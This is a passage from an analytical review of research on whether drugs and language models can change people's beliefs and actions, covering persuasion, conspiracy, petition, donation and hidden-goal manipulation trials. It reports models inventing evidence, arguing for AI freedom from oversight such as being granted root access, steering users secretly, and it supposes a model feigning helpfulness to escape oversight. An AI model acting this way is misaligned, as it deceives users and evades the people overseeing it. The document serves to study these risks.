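The review *Do psychedelics change beliefs?* argues that the drugs may change how much a person's feelings and other people's suggestions influence what the person believes, but probably don't create new beliefs themselves. *Right-Wing Psychedelia* uses cases to argue that the direction of any political change similarly depends on the user and the setting. If 100 people take psilocybin at a retreat run by a Buddhist teacher, some may leave as Buddhists, while others may feel surer of their Christianity or decide to change jobs. The teacher has influenced some of them, as a good preacher might, but he could not have chosen what any particular guest came to believe.

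Still, whoever runs the setting can presumably push people's beliefs in one direction. Timmermann and colleagues found that people's beliefs shifted more when they felt emotionally in tune with others at the ceremony, and that this effect depended on how readily they normally went along with their peers. The researchers did not record what the other guests or the trial staff believed, so they couldn't tell whether participants picked up their new views from the people around them.

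*Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* argues that psychedelics strongly help ritual groups pass on their beliefs by making members more suggestible. But it rejects the label "brainwashing" because participants reflect on what they hear and often remain ambivalent.

A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would randomly assign volunteers to guides who argue for opposite views, then give half of each guide's group a psychedelic and the other half a placebo. If the people on the drug ended up closer to their guide's view than the placebo group did, and stayed closer months later, the drug would have helped the guide choose their beliefs. Even a clear result would only show an effect on beliefs, and researchers would still need to test whether a guide could get people to do something for him that was against their own interests.

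### Truth drugs and drugged robberies

Scopolamine, which comes from plants of the nightshade family, became known as a "truth drug", like the barbiturates that psychiatrists gave to soldiers at Fort Dix. It prevents motion sickness in small doses but causes confusion, hallucinations and memory loss in larger ones, so what people say under its influence is as unreliable as what the soldiers said.

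Criminals rob people by drugging them with scopolamine or sedatives, usually in a drink. In Colombia, scopolamine is known as "devil's breath" and is said to turn people into zombies who empty their bank accounts on request. Some victims probably hand over a card and its PIN when asked. But their memories of the night are so poor that they can't reliably say whether they felt compelled to obey or were just too confused to object.

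A robber who drugs someone needs only a few hours of confusion, and if the victim passes out, the robber doesn't need obedience. The robber has to stay close by, and the wrong dose may kill the victim. Once the drug wears off, the robber has no control over the victim.

### Repeated doses in captivity or a group

In the modern studies, volunteers took a few doses at most and could go home afterwards. These studies can't show what would happen if someone drugged a person for months while keeping them locked up or inside a closed group. Cameron's patients in Montreal went through something like this, but drugs were only one part of their treatment.

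Some domineering leaders have given their followers LSD. Charles Manson gave it to followers who went on to commit murders in California in 1969, and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used it in initiations. These followers also lived with their group and depended on it. Other groups have persuaded members to kill without LSD, so it is unclear how much the drug added, if anything. To find out, researchers would need to compare groups that used LSD with otherwise identical groups that didn't.

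LSD might strengthen such a group's influence by making members more suggestible while the leader talks to them. But the body gets used to LSD within days, so a leader couldn't keep followers in that state by giving them the same dose every morning. He would have to rely on the group between doses. An AI system using the same method would need people to give out the drug and run the house.

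## Experiments on how far language models change beliefs

People typically rate a policy around 10 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100 after a conversation with a chatbot that argues for it. Most of that shift disappears within a year. In typed conversation, recent language models persuade better than champion debaters and professional canvassers.

These experiments are much larger and better controlled than the research on hypnosis or drugs, but they test something milder. Participants can leave whenever they like, and nobody asks them to act against their own interests.

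### How much people usually persuade each other

In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that leaflets, phone calls and visits from canvassers had zero effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people by contacting them months before the vote, but the effect faded before election day.

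Deep canvassing is the best-known exception. The canvasser talks to a voter for about ten minutes, asks open questions, listens without judging and invites the voter to recall a time when they were treated unfairly. In a Miami experiment that Broockman and Kalla published in 2016, canvassers talked to some voters about transgender people and to others about recycling. The voters who had talked about transgender people became less prejudiced against them, and the difference lasted at least three months. Later experiments by the same researchers found smaller effects, which also lasted for months.

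Comparing these results directly with chatbot trials would be unfair. Voters can refuse to talk to a canvasser, while paid survey participants have already agreed to chat. People are also less likely to change their choice of candidate than their opinion of a policy they have rarely thought about. In a fair comparison, people and chatbots would argue for the same things to the same audience.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

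*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined which features of a chatbot make it most persuasive. In three experiments, later published in *Science*, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position the researchers had picked. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

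Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, building a model with ten times as much computing added about 1.8 points. Size and persuasiveness were not reliably linked among commercial models, whose developers train them further in different ways. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

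The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference. A method that worked better had the model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, while a second model, trained on past conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This increased the persuasive effect of two openly available models by 2.3 points on average, but that of the commercial models by only about 0.6 points. It made the smaller open model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so someone with modest resources could build a fairly persuasive chatbot without the cooperation of a large AI company.

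The models' instructions also affected how much they persuaded people. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to use deep canvassing did worse than those with the simple instruction. Deep canvassing may depend on having a real person at the door, or it may work better for reducing prejudice than for changing views on topics like tax policy.

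Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The result counts against the idea that an AI system could easily find an argument that a particular person can't resist. It is weaker evidence about a system that has read years of someone's private messages, which would contain far more information about them than a short survey.

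Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. A 26.5-point shift could take someone from fairly firm opposition, say 25 out of 100, to the middle of the scale.

### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

Some psychologists think that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs, which would make believers hard to reach with facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this by having believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence chosen for that person. Costello and colleagues reported that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect was still there two months later. (They issued a correction in September 2026, and the samples for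 the two experiments now stand at 748 and 1,346 people.)

That study couldn't show whether the chatbot had succeeded because it was right or because it argued well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested chatbots arguing for conspiracy theories as well as against them. Each participant picked a theory they were unsure about. An automated fact check rated about nine in ten of these theories false.

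In the experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 11.9 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.9 points when the chatbot argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards produced similar results, so the safeguards evidently did little to stop the standard version from promoting conspiracy theories.

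One participant suspected that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated their confidence at 49 out of 100. GPT-4o backed the theory with invented evidence. By the end of the conversation, the participant's confidence had risen to 99, and they wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, their confidence fell to 10.

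Most people moved much less than this. In the experiment with the unprotected GPT-4o, 7% of people moved at least 40 points towards the theory when the chatbot argued for it, and 16% moved that far away from it when the chatbot argued against it. The experiment had no control group, so some of these people might have given a very different answer the second time anyway. However, earlier experiments of this kind found almost no average change in people who chatted about something else.

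Corrections worked well. After the standard GPT-4o promoted a theory and then corrected its false claims, people believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start. But they got the correction immediately, along with an admission that the chatbot had misled them. Someone deceived by a chatbot outside an experiment might not get either for a long time.

Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference. An attacker could use these findings to target people who are easier to persuade, but trust in AI only slightly changes the odds of persuading any particular person.

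In a further experiment, people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation with the chatbot. Arguments against the theory made them much less willing to share posts supporting it. Arguments for the theory had little effect on what they would share, although they changed what people privately believed much more. People may have worried about their reputation if the theory turned out to be false.

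### Language models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the fairest comparison between language models and people so far. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The paper's first three experiments covered ten UK policy proposals and 16,088 conversations.

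Each participant rated a proposal, had a typed conversation with either a language model or a person, without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The researchers used several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told them all to argue with facts and evidence.

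They also went to great lengths to find and motivate good human persuaders.

| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Average effect compared with the control group (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online survey workers, with no preparation | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week to prepare | 6.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
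| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 coached elite debaters | Returning debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | Told to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and earned more when they did well compared with the AI. The top performer also won £1,000. The language models still beat the debaters by 4.6 points when the researchers pooled all three experiments, and by 6.0 points in the experiment where the two groups first competed.

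When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, none matched the AI. The best, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points. The humans' choice of approach didn't explain the gap. In most human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those based on facts.

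Among participants who started out against a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a language model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. These figures count everyone who changed sides, regardless of how far they moved, so someone whose support rose from 45 to 55 counts the same as someone whose support rose from 5 to 95.

For the second experiment, the researchers built a coaching tool for the debaters. The debaters could use it to practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their average effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

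The AI lost this lead when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers made some of the models wait about 92 seconds and write about as much as a debater. The estimated difference between these models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

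The models seem to have won mainly by writing far more than the debaters in the same conversation. If they had won by understanding people's weaknesses in a way that debaters didn't, they should have kept some of their lead when limited to short, slow messages. Their advantage is still real, because chatbots won't have to wait 92 seconds outside an experiment.

The typed format probably favoured the AI in other ways. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied, and debaters normally speak aloud. The persuaders were also talking to strangers. A friend, a doctor or someone talking face to face might do much better than a debating champion typing to a stranger.

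### Why more claims persuade people

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Rents in this city have doubled since 2015" counts, but "everyone deserves a decent home" doesn't. The language models made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed them down.

Groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive. In the first two experiments of the 2026 study, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between groups. After adjusting for claim density, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. In their earlier experiments, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

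There are several possible reasons for this. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a long list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

Claim density probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a 54% increase, which puts their average at four or five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. So each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded people in some other way. The experiment also changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims together, so it can't isolate the effect of each.

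Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally, most likely because people couldn't tell them apart. A 14-minute conversation with 37 claims contains more than two a minute, which is too fast for anyone to check. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

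When researchers told one model to make up information in the 2025 experiments, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. But pushing a model to produce lots of information tends to make it less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

Requiring a model to be accurate can still matter when the facts favour one side. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points, but its arguments against them remained about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

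Even when GPT-4o did promote the theory truthfully, it was only about two-thirds as effective as it had been without the instruction. Across the whole experiment it made nearly as many checkable claims as before, so the true claims it could find for a false theory were probably weaker. Ordinary policy disputes, such as whether to build more roads, have plenty of true facts on either side, so a model has less need to invent any.

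A chatbot could mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch this. For example, the chatbot might list a company's donations to politicians and the contracts the company later won, but leave out that every rival had donated too.

### How much of the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, a median of 10 months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

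The remaining effect is real but hard to measure precisely. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect.

This follow-up is the best available evidence on how long AI persuasion lasts, because it covers a longer period than earlier studies and uses fairly recent models. The researchers didn't register it in advance, so they had more freedom to choose among analyses. About three in ten participants didn't answer, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to answer as those who had talked to a person. The result also fits the 2025 experiments, in which 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Much of the loss therefore seems to come early.

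Even with an average of 1.9 points, a few people could have changed their minds completely. But they would only have a new opinion about a policy, which is far from durable control.

The September results are much weaker evidence about people who use chatbots every day. Each participant had one paid conversation about a given proposal and then went back to ordinary life, with its news, friends and opposing arguments. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening might hear its point of view hundreds of times in the period between that conversation and the follow-up.

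Suppose a chatbot moves a person by 10 points once a month, and 40% of the total shift remains at the next conversation. The total shift would be 14 points after the second conversation (10 + 0.4 × 10) and 15.6 after the third, and it would level off at just under 17. On these assumptions, repetition would sustain the effect but not increase it very far.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The tenth conversation might do almost nothing because the person has already heard the arguments, or it might do more because they now trust the chatbot. A chatbot that people use daily could also influence them on many subjects at once. But most people don't open a chatbot to spend 14 minutes on housing policy, and they can close it if it lectures them. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to chatbots with different points of view and follow them through months of normal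 use.

### Whether models will argue for harmful acts

A persuasive model can only do harm this way if it complies with the request. In the conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed their instructions to promote a theory, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 followed them in only about a fifth of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. We can learn little from this result about how persuasive GPT-5.2 would have been if it had complied.

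In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured whether language models were willing to attempt persuasion, separately from whether they succeeded. Many of the researchers work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They told each model to persuade a user of 600 statements, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to calls for kidnapping and murder. Another language model played the user, who started out disagreeing. A third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and its judgements matched those of human raters 84% of the time.

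Every model tried to persuade the user of harmless statements. The researchers also included 100 statements that almost everyone would agree were harmful, and GPT-4o argued for 59 of them. When they instead asked GPT-4o to help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse requests for help with a crime, but not requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

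*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would argue for harmful statements, including some about the AI's own freedom from human oversight. One example was "You should grant me root access to the system", meaning full control of a computer. Most of the models argued for nearly all the statements about oversight when told to.

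Newer models differ widely in how often they will argue for extreme positions. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clearly harmful statements, but refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on escaping human control. Gemini 3 Pro argued for about 90% of the harmful statements on its low reasoning setting, but only about 25% on its high one. Developers can evidently train a model to refuse these requests, but a newer model won't necessarily refuse more often than the one it replaces.

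None of this shows that a person would have been persuaded. Researchers can't ethically try to talk real people into murder, and a language model playing a sceptic is a poor substitute for a real person. People probably resist a call to violence much more strongly than an argument about housing. But a recruiter for a violent group could have a chatbot approach thousands of strangers, and might need only one or two of them to agree.

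The tests also measured whether models followed an explicit instruction, so they can't show whether a model would try to influence people on its own initiative, or how. A model trying to escape oversight might spend weeks being helpful before it asked for anything, and a judge looking for persuasive messages could easily miss that.

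## Experiments on whether language models change what people do

A few minutes of conversation with a language model can get people to sign a petition, give away part of a small bonus or choose one free book over another. Some of these effects are large, but people gave up very little, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. There seems to be no published trial in which a chatbot got people to make a substantial sacrifice against their own judgement.

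### Why a new opinion may not lead to an act

People's opinions can change without their behaviour changing, and vice versa. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that his bank lends too much to coal companies. He may never get round to switching, because he would have to choose another bank, fill in forms and tell his employer where to send his pay. His neighbour has disapproved of the same bank for years, and she switches the day a friend sends her a link to an application form.

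Psychologists call the difference between what people intend to do and what they do the intention–behaviour gap. It makes opinion surveys an unreliable guide to behaviour. In the conspiracy experiments, for example, people who came to believe a theory more strongly were hardly more willing to post about it. The gap also means that someone who only wants people to act a certain way can sometimes get them to do so without persuading them, as North Korean interrogators did when they told airmen what to confess.

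### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured people's actions as well as their opinions. Their two experiments involved 14,779 UK adults and ten real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Each person talked for about seven minutes with a language model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers told the model to get the person to sign a particular petition without revealing this aim. A control group instead chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

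Everyone could then sign the petition, but they had to enter their real name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second result means that about 20 more people signed per 100 who talked to a persuading model than per 100 in the control group. The second experiment used newer models, but it also used different instructions and some different petitions, so the higher figure doesn't show that models had become more persuasive in six months.

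Other acts changed less. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuading model gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus worth between 50p and £4. Participants could also raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had talked to a persuading model clicked 2.3 more times on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. The clicking was tedious and was the only task that took sustained effort.

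The control group had the same opportunity to sign but had not spent seven minutes being encouraged to. No group in the experiments received only a plain request or a short leaflet. Some of the 20 extra signatures may therefore have come from simply asking, which could also be done in person or by email.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points. Leading them through a series of growing commitments, from sharing a value to promising to sign, added 20.6. Giving facts about the issue added the least, 16.2. Four others added between 16.2 and 20.6: appealing to sympathy and outrage, describing the person as someone who acts on their values, asking them to imagine regretting it if they didn't sign, and explaining what one signature could achieve. A model that could combine all of these approaches added the most, 23.7.

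The best strategy therefore beat the worst by only 7.5 points. If one of these well-known techniques could make people obey, it should have beaten the others by much more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in using AI this way may be getting people to have the conversation at all.

### Changing minds and collecting signatures

The chatbots that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on opinion and on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero.

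These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, so they can't show whether the people who changed their minds were also the ones who signed. The researchers could also have missed a moderate relationship, because they tested only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other.

In the first experiment, models told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models with other instructions. But they raised signing by about the same amount, 12 points compared with 13. In the second experiment, giving facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. Findings about what makes a chatbot good at changing beliefs, such as the number of claims it makes, may therefore be a poor guide to what makes it good at getting people to act.

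Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't strongly supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so other researchers should check it with new data. If it holds up, the chatbots mainly got sympathetic people to act on views they already held, which political scientists call mobilisation.

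Mobilisation can decide an election, but it is far from control. A woman who wants more protection for trees is following her own judgement when she signs a petition for it. An attacker could still use mobilisation by looking for people already inclined to help. If Maria had long thought that the public should see her firm's confidential file, a chatbot might only need to suggest a good time to send it.

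### Donations and what remained of them

Language models can also raise more money than professional fundraisers, at least in typed conversation and with small sums. In the last experiment of their study comparing AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which explained what individual donations achieve. Others first talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

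Compared with a control group, people gave 21.3p more of their bonus after talking to Claude and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser, a difference of 14.7p. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and the average donation among those who gave was about 13p higher. Much of Claude's lead therefore came from people who would probably have given something to a canvasser too.

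About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. This time nobody tried to persuade them. Those who had talked to Claude gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2p less to 5.0p more. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new decision.

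The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and it can't rule out a lasting difference of a few pence. But Claude's original lead of almost 15p clearly hadn't lasted. This isn't surprising after a single ten-minute conversation that wasn't meant to create a habit of giving. The charity still kept the first donation, just as a fraudster would keep money obtained this way.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

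The petition and donation trials used causes that many people would gladly support. Other researchers have tested assistants that secretly push people towards worse choices.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to consider either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that might not exist and one with hidden subscription costs, and the harmful ways of coping included blaming oneself. People rated the options, discussed them for at least ten turns with an assistant built on GPT-4o, and rated them again.

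One group had a neutral assistant that tried to help. A second group's assistant had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third group's had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. In decisions about purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second assistant and 59.6% with the third, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the second assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one.) In decisions about emotional problems, they switched in 42.3% of cases with the second assistant, 41.5% with the third and 12.8% with the neutral one.

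These are big differences, but the choices were imaginary, so nobody spent money or had to live with the outcome. The products also had no brand names, which left people with little to go on besides short descriptions and the assistant's advice. Someone who picks a worthless fitness tracker because an assistant misled them is still acting on their own aim of getting a good one. The assistant has deceived them about how to get it, which can do real harm.

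Google DeepMind ran a much larger trial with small amounts of money at stake. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro instructed to push one side with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. Others talked to a version with the same hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate and a ban on deception. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.

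The researchers then offered every participant a chance to act. Participants didn't know that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious. These percentages are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Act | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini with only a hidden goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group | 15% | 15% | 12% |
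| Ask to consult a financial adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Invest an extra bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Ask to consult a health adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Give up part of a bonus to try a supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The differences between Gemini and the cards were statistically significant only for petitions and investments. The cards were also one-sided, so the table shows how much more effect the conversation had than ordinary slanted material. The effects would probably look larger compared with a neutral chat. The results varied between countries, especially between India and the other two.

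Preferences again moved more than behaviour. Among people who initially favoured the other supplement, 55% switched after talking to the manipulative Gemini, compared with 46% after reading the cards. But the two groups were about equally likely to give up money for a trial. In the investment task, 65% changed their preferred fund, compared with 35% of those who read the cards, but the share who then invested their bonus rose by only ten percentage points.

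The strongest effect on a real choice comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers picked an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 26.8% of those who used a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. The five models they tested produced similar results.

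The chatbot therefore changed the choice of almost four people in ten compared with the search page, in a direction picked at random. However, most people cared very little about the choice. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of their book, between 61% and 70% took the money, depending on the group. People the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to take it than the others. After the researchers explained which books had been sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five more percentage points in the persuasion groups. It is much easier to steer someone between two books worth less than a dollar each to them than to make them give up something they value.

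### Whether manipulative tactics help and whether people notice

Explicitly manipulative tactics added little in these trials. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, the assistant given a list of tactics did no better than the one given only a secret goal. In Google DeepMind's trial, Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its policy messages when told to, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The two versions still got almost the same number of people to act.

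Some tactics may backfire. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it cast doubt on other sources of information or blamed another group. These are correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

A hidden goal is harder for a developer to detect than a crude tactic. An assistant can leave out the best option and sound enthusiastic about another without writing a sentence that looks manipulative, so checks for threats and guilt trips would miss this.

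Users, too, often fail to notice when a chatbot is manipulating them. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, only 22% of the people the chatbot steered towards sponsored books said they had noticed any bias. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, this fell to 15%, but the share choosing a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, more than three-quarters of people with a manipulative assistant called it helpful. But among people discussing purchases, 29% of those using the assistant with a list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those using the one without the list.

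It isn't clear how much warnings help. Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books as sponsored. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly lower than without the warning. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars that encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, cites an experiment in which a warning at the moment of manipulation reduced compliance. A general label may be easier to ignore than a warning about the message someone has just read.

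### How far the results are from durable control

Some of these experiments come fairly close to durable control in one respect. The researchers picked a petition or a book at random, and the model got a fair number of people to sign or choose it. To show control, the model would also have to get the same people to do a further act that it names and they dislike, which the researchers didn't test in any of the trials.

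There is also little sign that people acted against their own judgement. In Google DeepMind's trial, each person could sign a petition that matched the opinion they had just given, and invest in the strategy they had just chosen. The acts were legal and took a few minutes at most. Maria could lose her job and perhaps her freedom for passing on the confidential file, so people's willingness to give a charity 20p is almost no evidence of whether she would do it.

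The setting probably made people more willing as well. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot, and many would have left the chat outside a study. Participants could also trust the researchers not to let them do anything dangerous, as the students in Sydney did.

Even when the act took little effort, most people didn't do anything they wouldn't have done anyway. The petition conversations changed the behaviour of at most about one person in five, and the researchers couldn't have predicted exactly which ones. That rate is good enough for a campaign collecting signatures, but not for someone who needs a particular judge or engineer to act.

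### What a harder test would need

A real test of control would start by recording what people refuse to do and why. Researchers would then randomly assign them to a chatbot that asks them to do one of those things, a person who asks for the same thing, or a short written request. Without the last two groups, nobody could tell what the chatbot added. The request would have to seem unconnected to the study. After the conversations ended, the researchers would check over several months whether people kept complying and whether they followed new instructions.

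The researchers would also have to choose their targets in advance and count everyone, including those who stopped replying. And they would need many people. If a chatbot could get one person in 1,000 to do something seriously harmful, there would still be about a 37% chance that nobody did so in a trial that exposed 1,000 people to it (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37).

The most informative version of this trial would cause participants real harm, and no ethics committee would approve it. Akbulut and colleagues say that deliberately causing such harm is indefensible, and cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people. Faking the harm would raise the same problems as the staged heroin sale.

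Ethical safeguards could also make the trials underestimate the danger to the most vulnerable users. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, but a real manipulator might seek them out.

Researchers can more easily study costly acts that benefit the person or their family. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a trial in China with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15, drawn from 180 school classes. HPV is a virus that can cause cervical cancer, and most families there have to pay for the vaccine themselves. Parents in half of the classes could use a vaccine chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% of the parents offered the chatbot had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those who received only the usual care.

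That is about five more girls in every 100. It shows that chatbots can affect decisions that take money and a trip to a clinic, as well as clicks and signatures. But almost all parents already want to protect their daughters' health, and the comparison group didn't get an equally thorough reminder from a nurse or a leaflet. Parents in the chatbot group were also much more likely to consult a health professional (49.1% compared with 17.6%), so doctors and nurses may have done some of the persuading.

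Some evidence also suggests that people act on a chatbot's advice in important personal matters. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. These results are self-reported, and someone who asks for career advice may already be leaning towards the answer they get.

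Researchers could use the same approach to study repeated acts. A chatbot could encourage people to exercise or save money every week for six months, and the researchers could then withdraw it and record who kept going. This would show how long a chatbot's influence on behaviour lasts after the conversations end, but not whether a chatbot could make people do something they thought was wrong.

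## What has been observed in users of deployed chatbots

Some people have come to serious harm during long conversations with chatbots, and others have followed a chatbot's advice and regretted it. But there seems to be no documented case in which a language model picked a goal of its own and kept a person working towards it.

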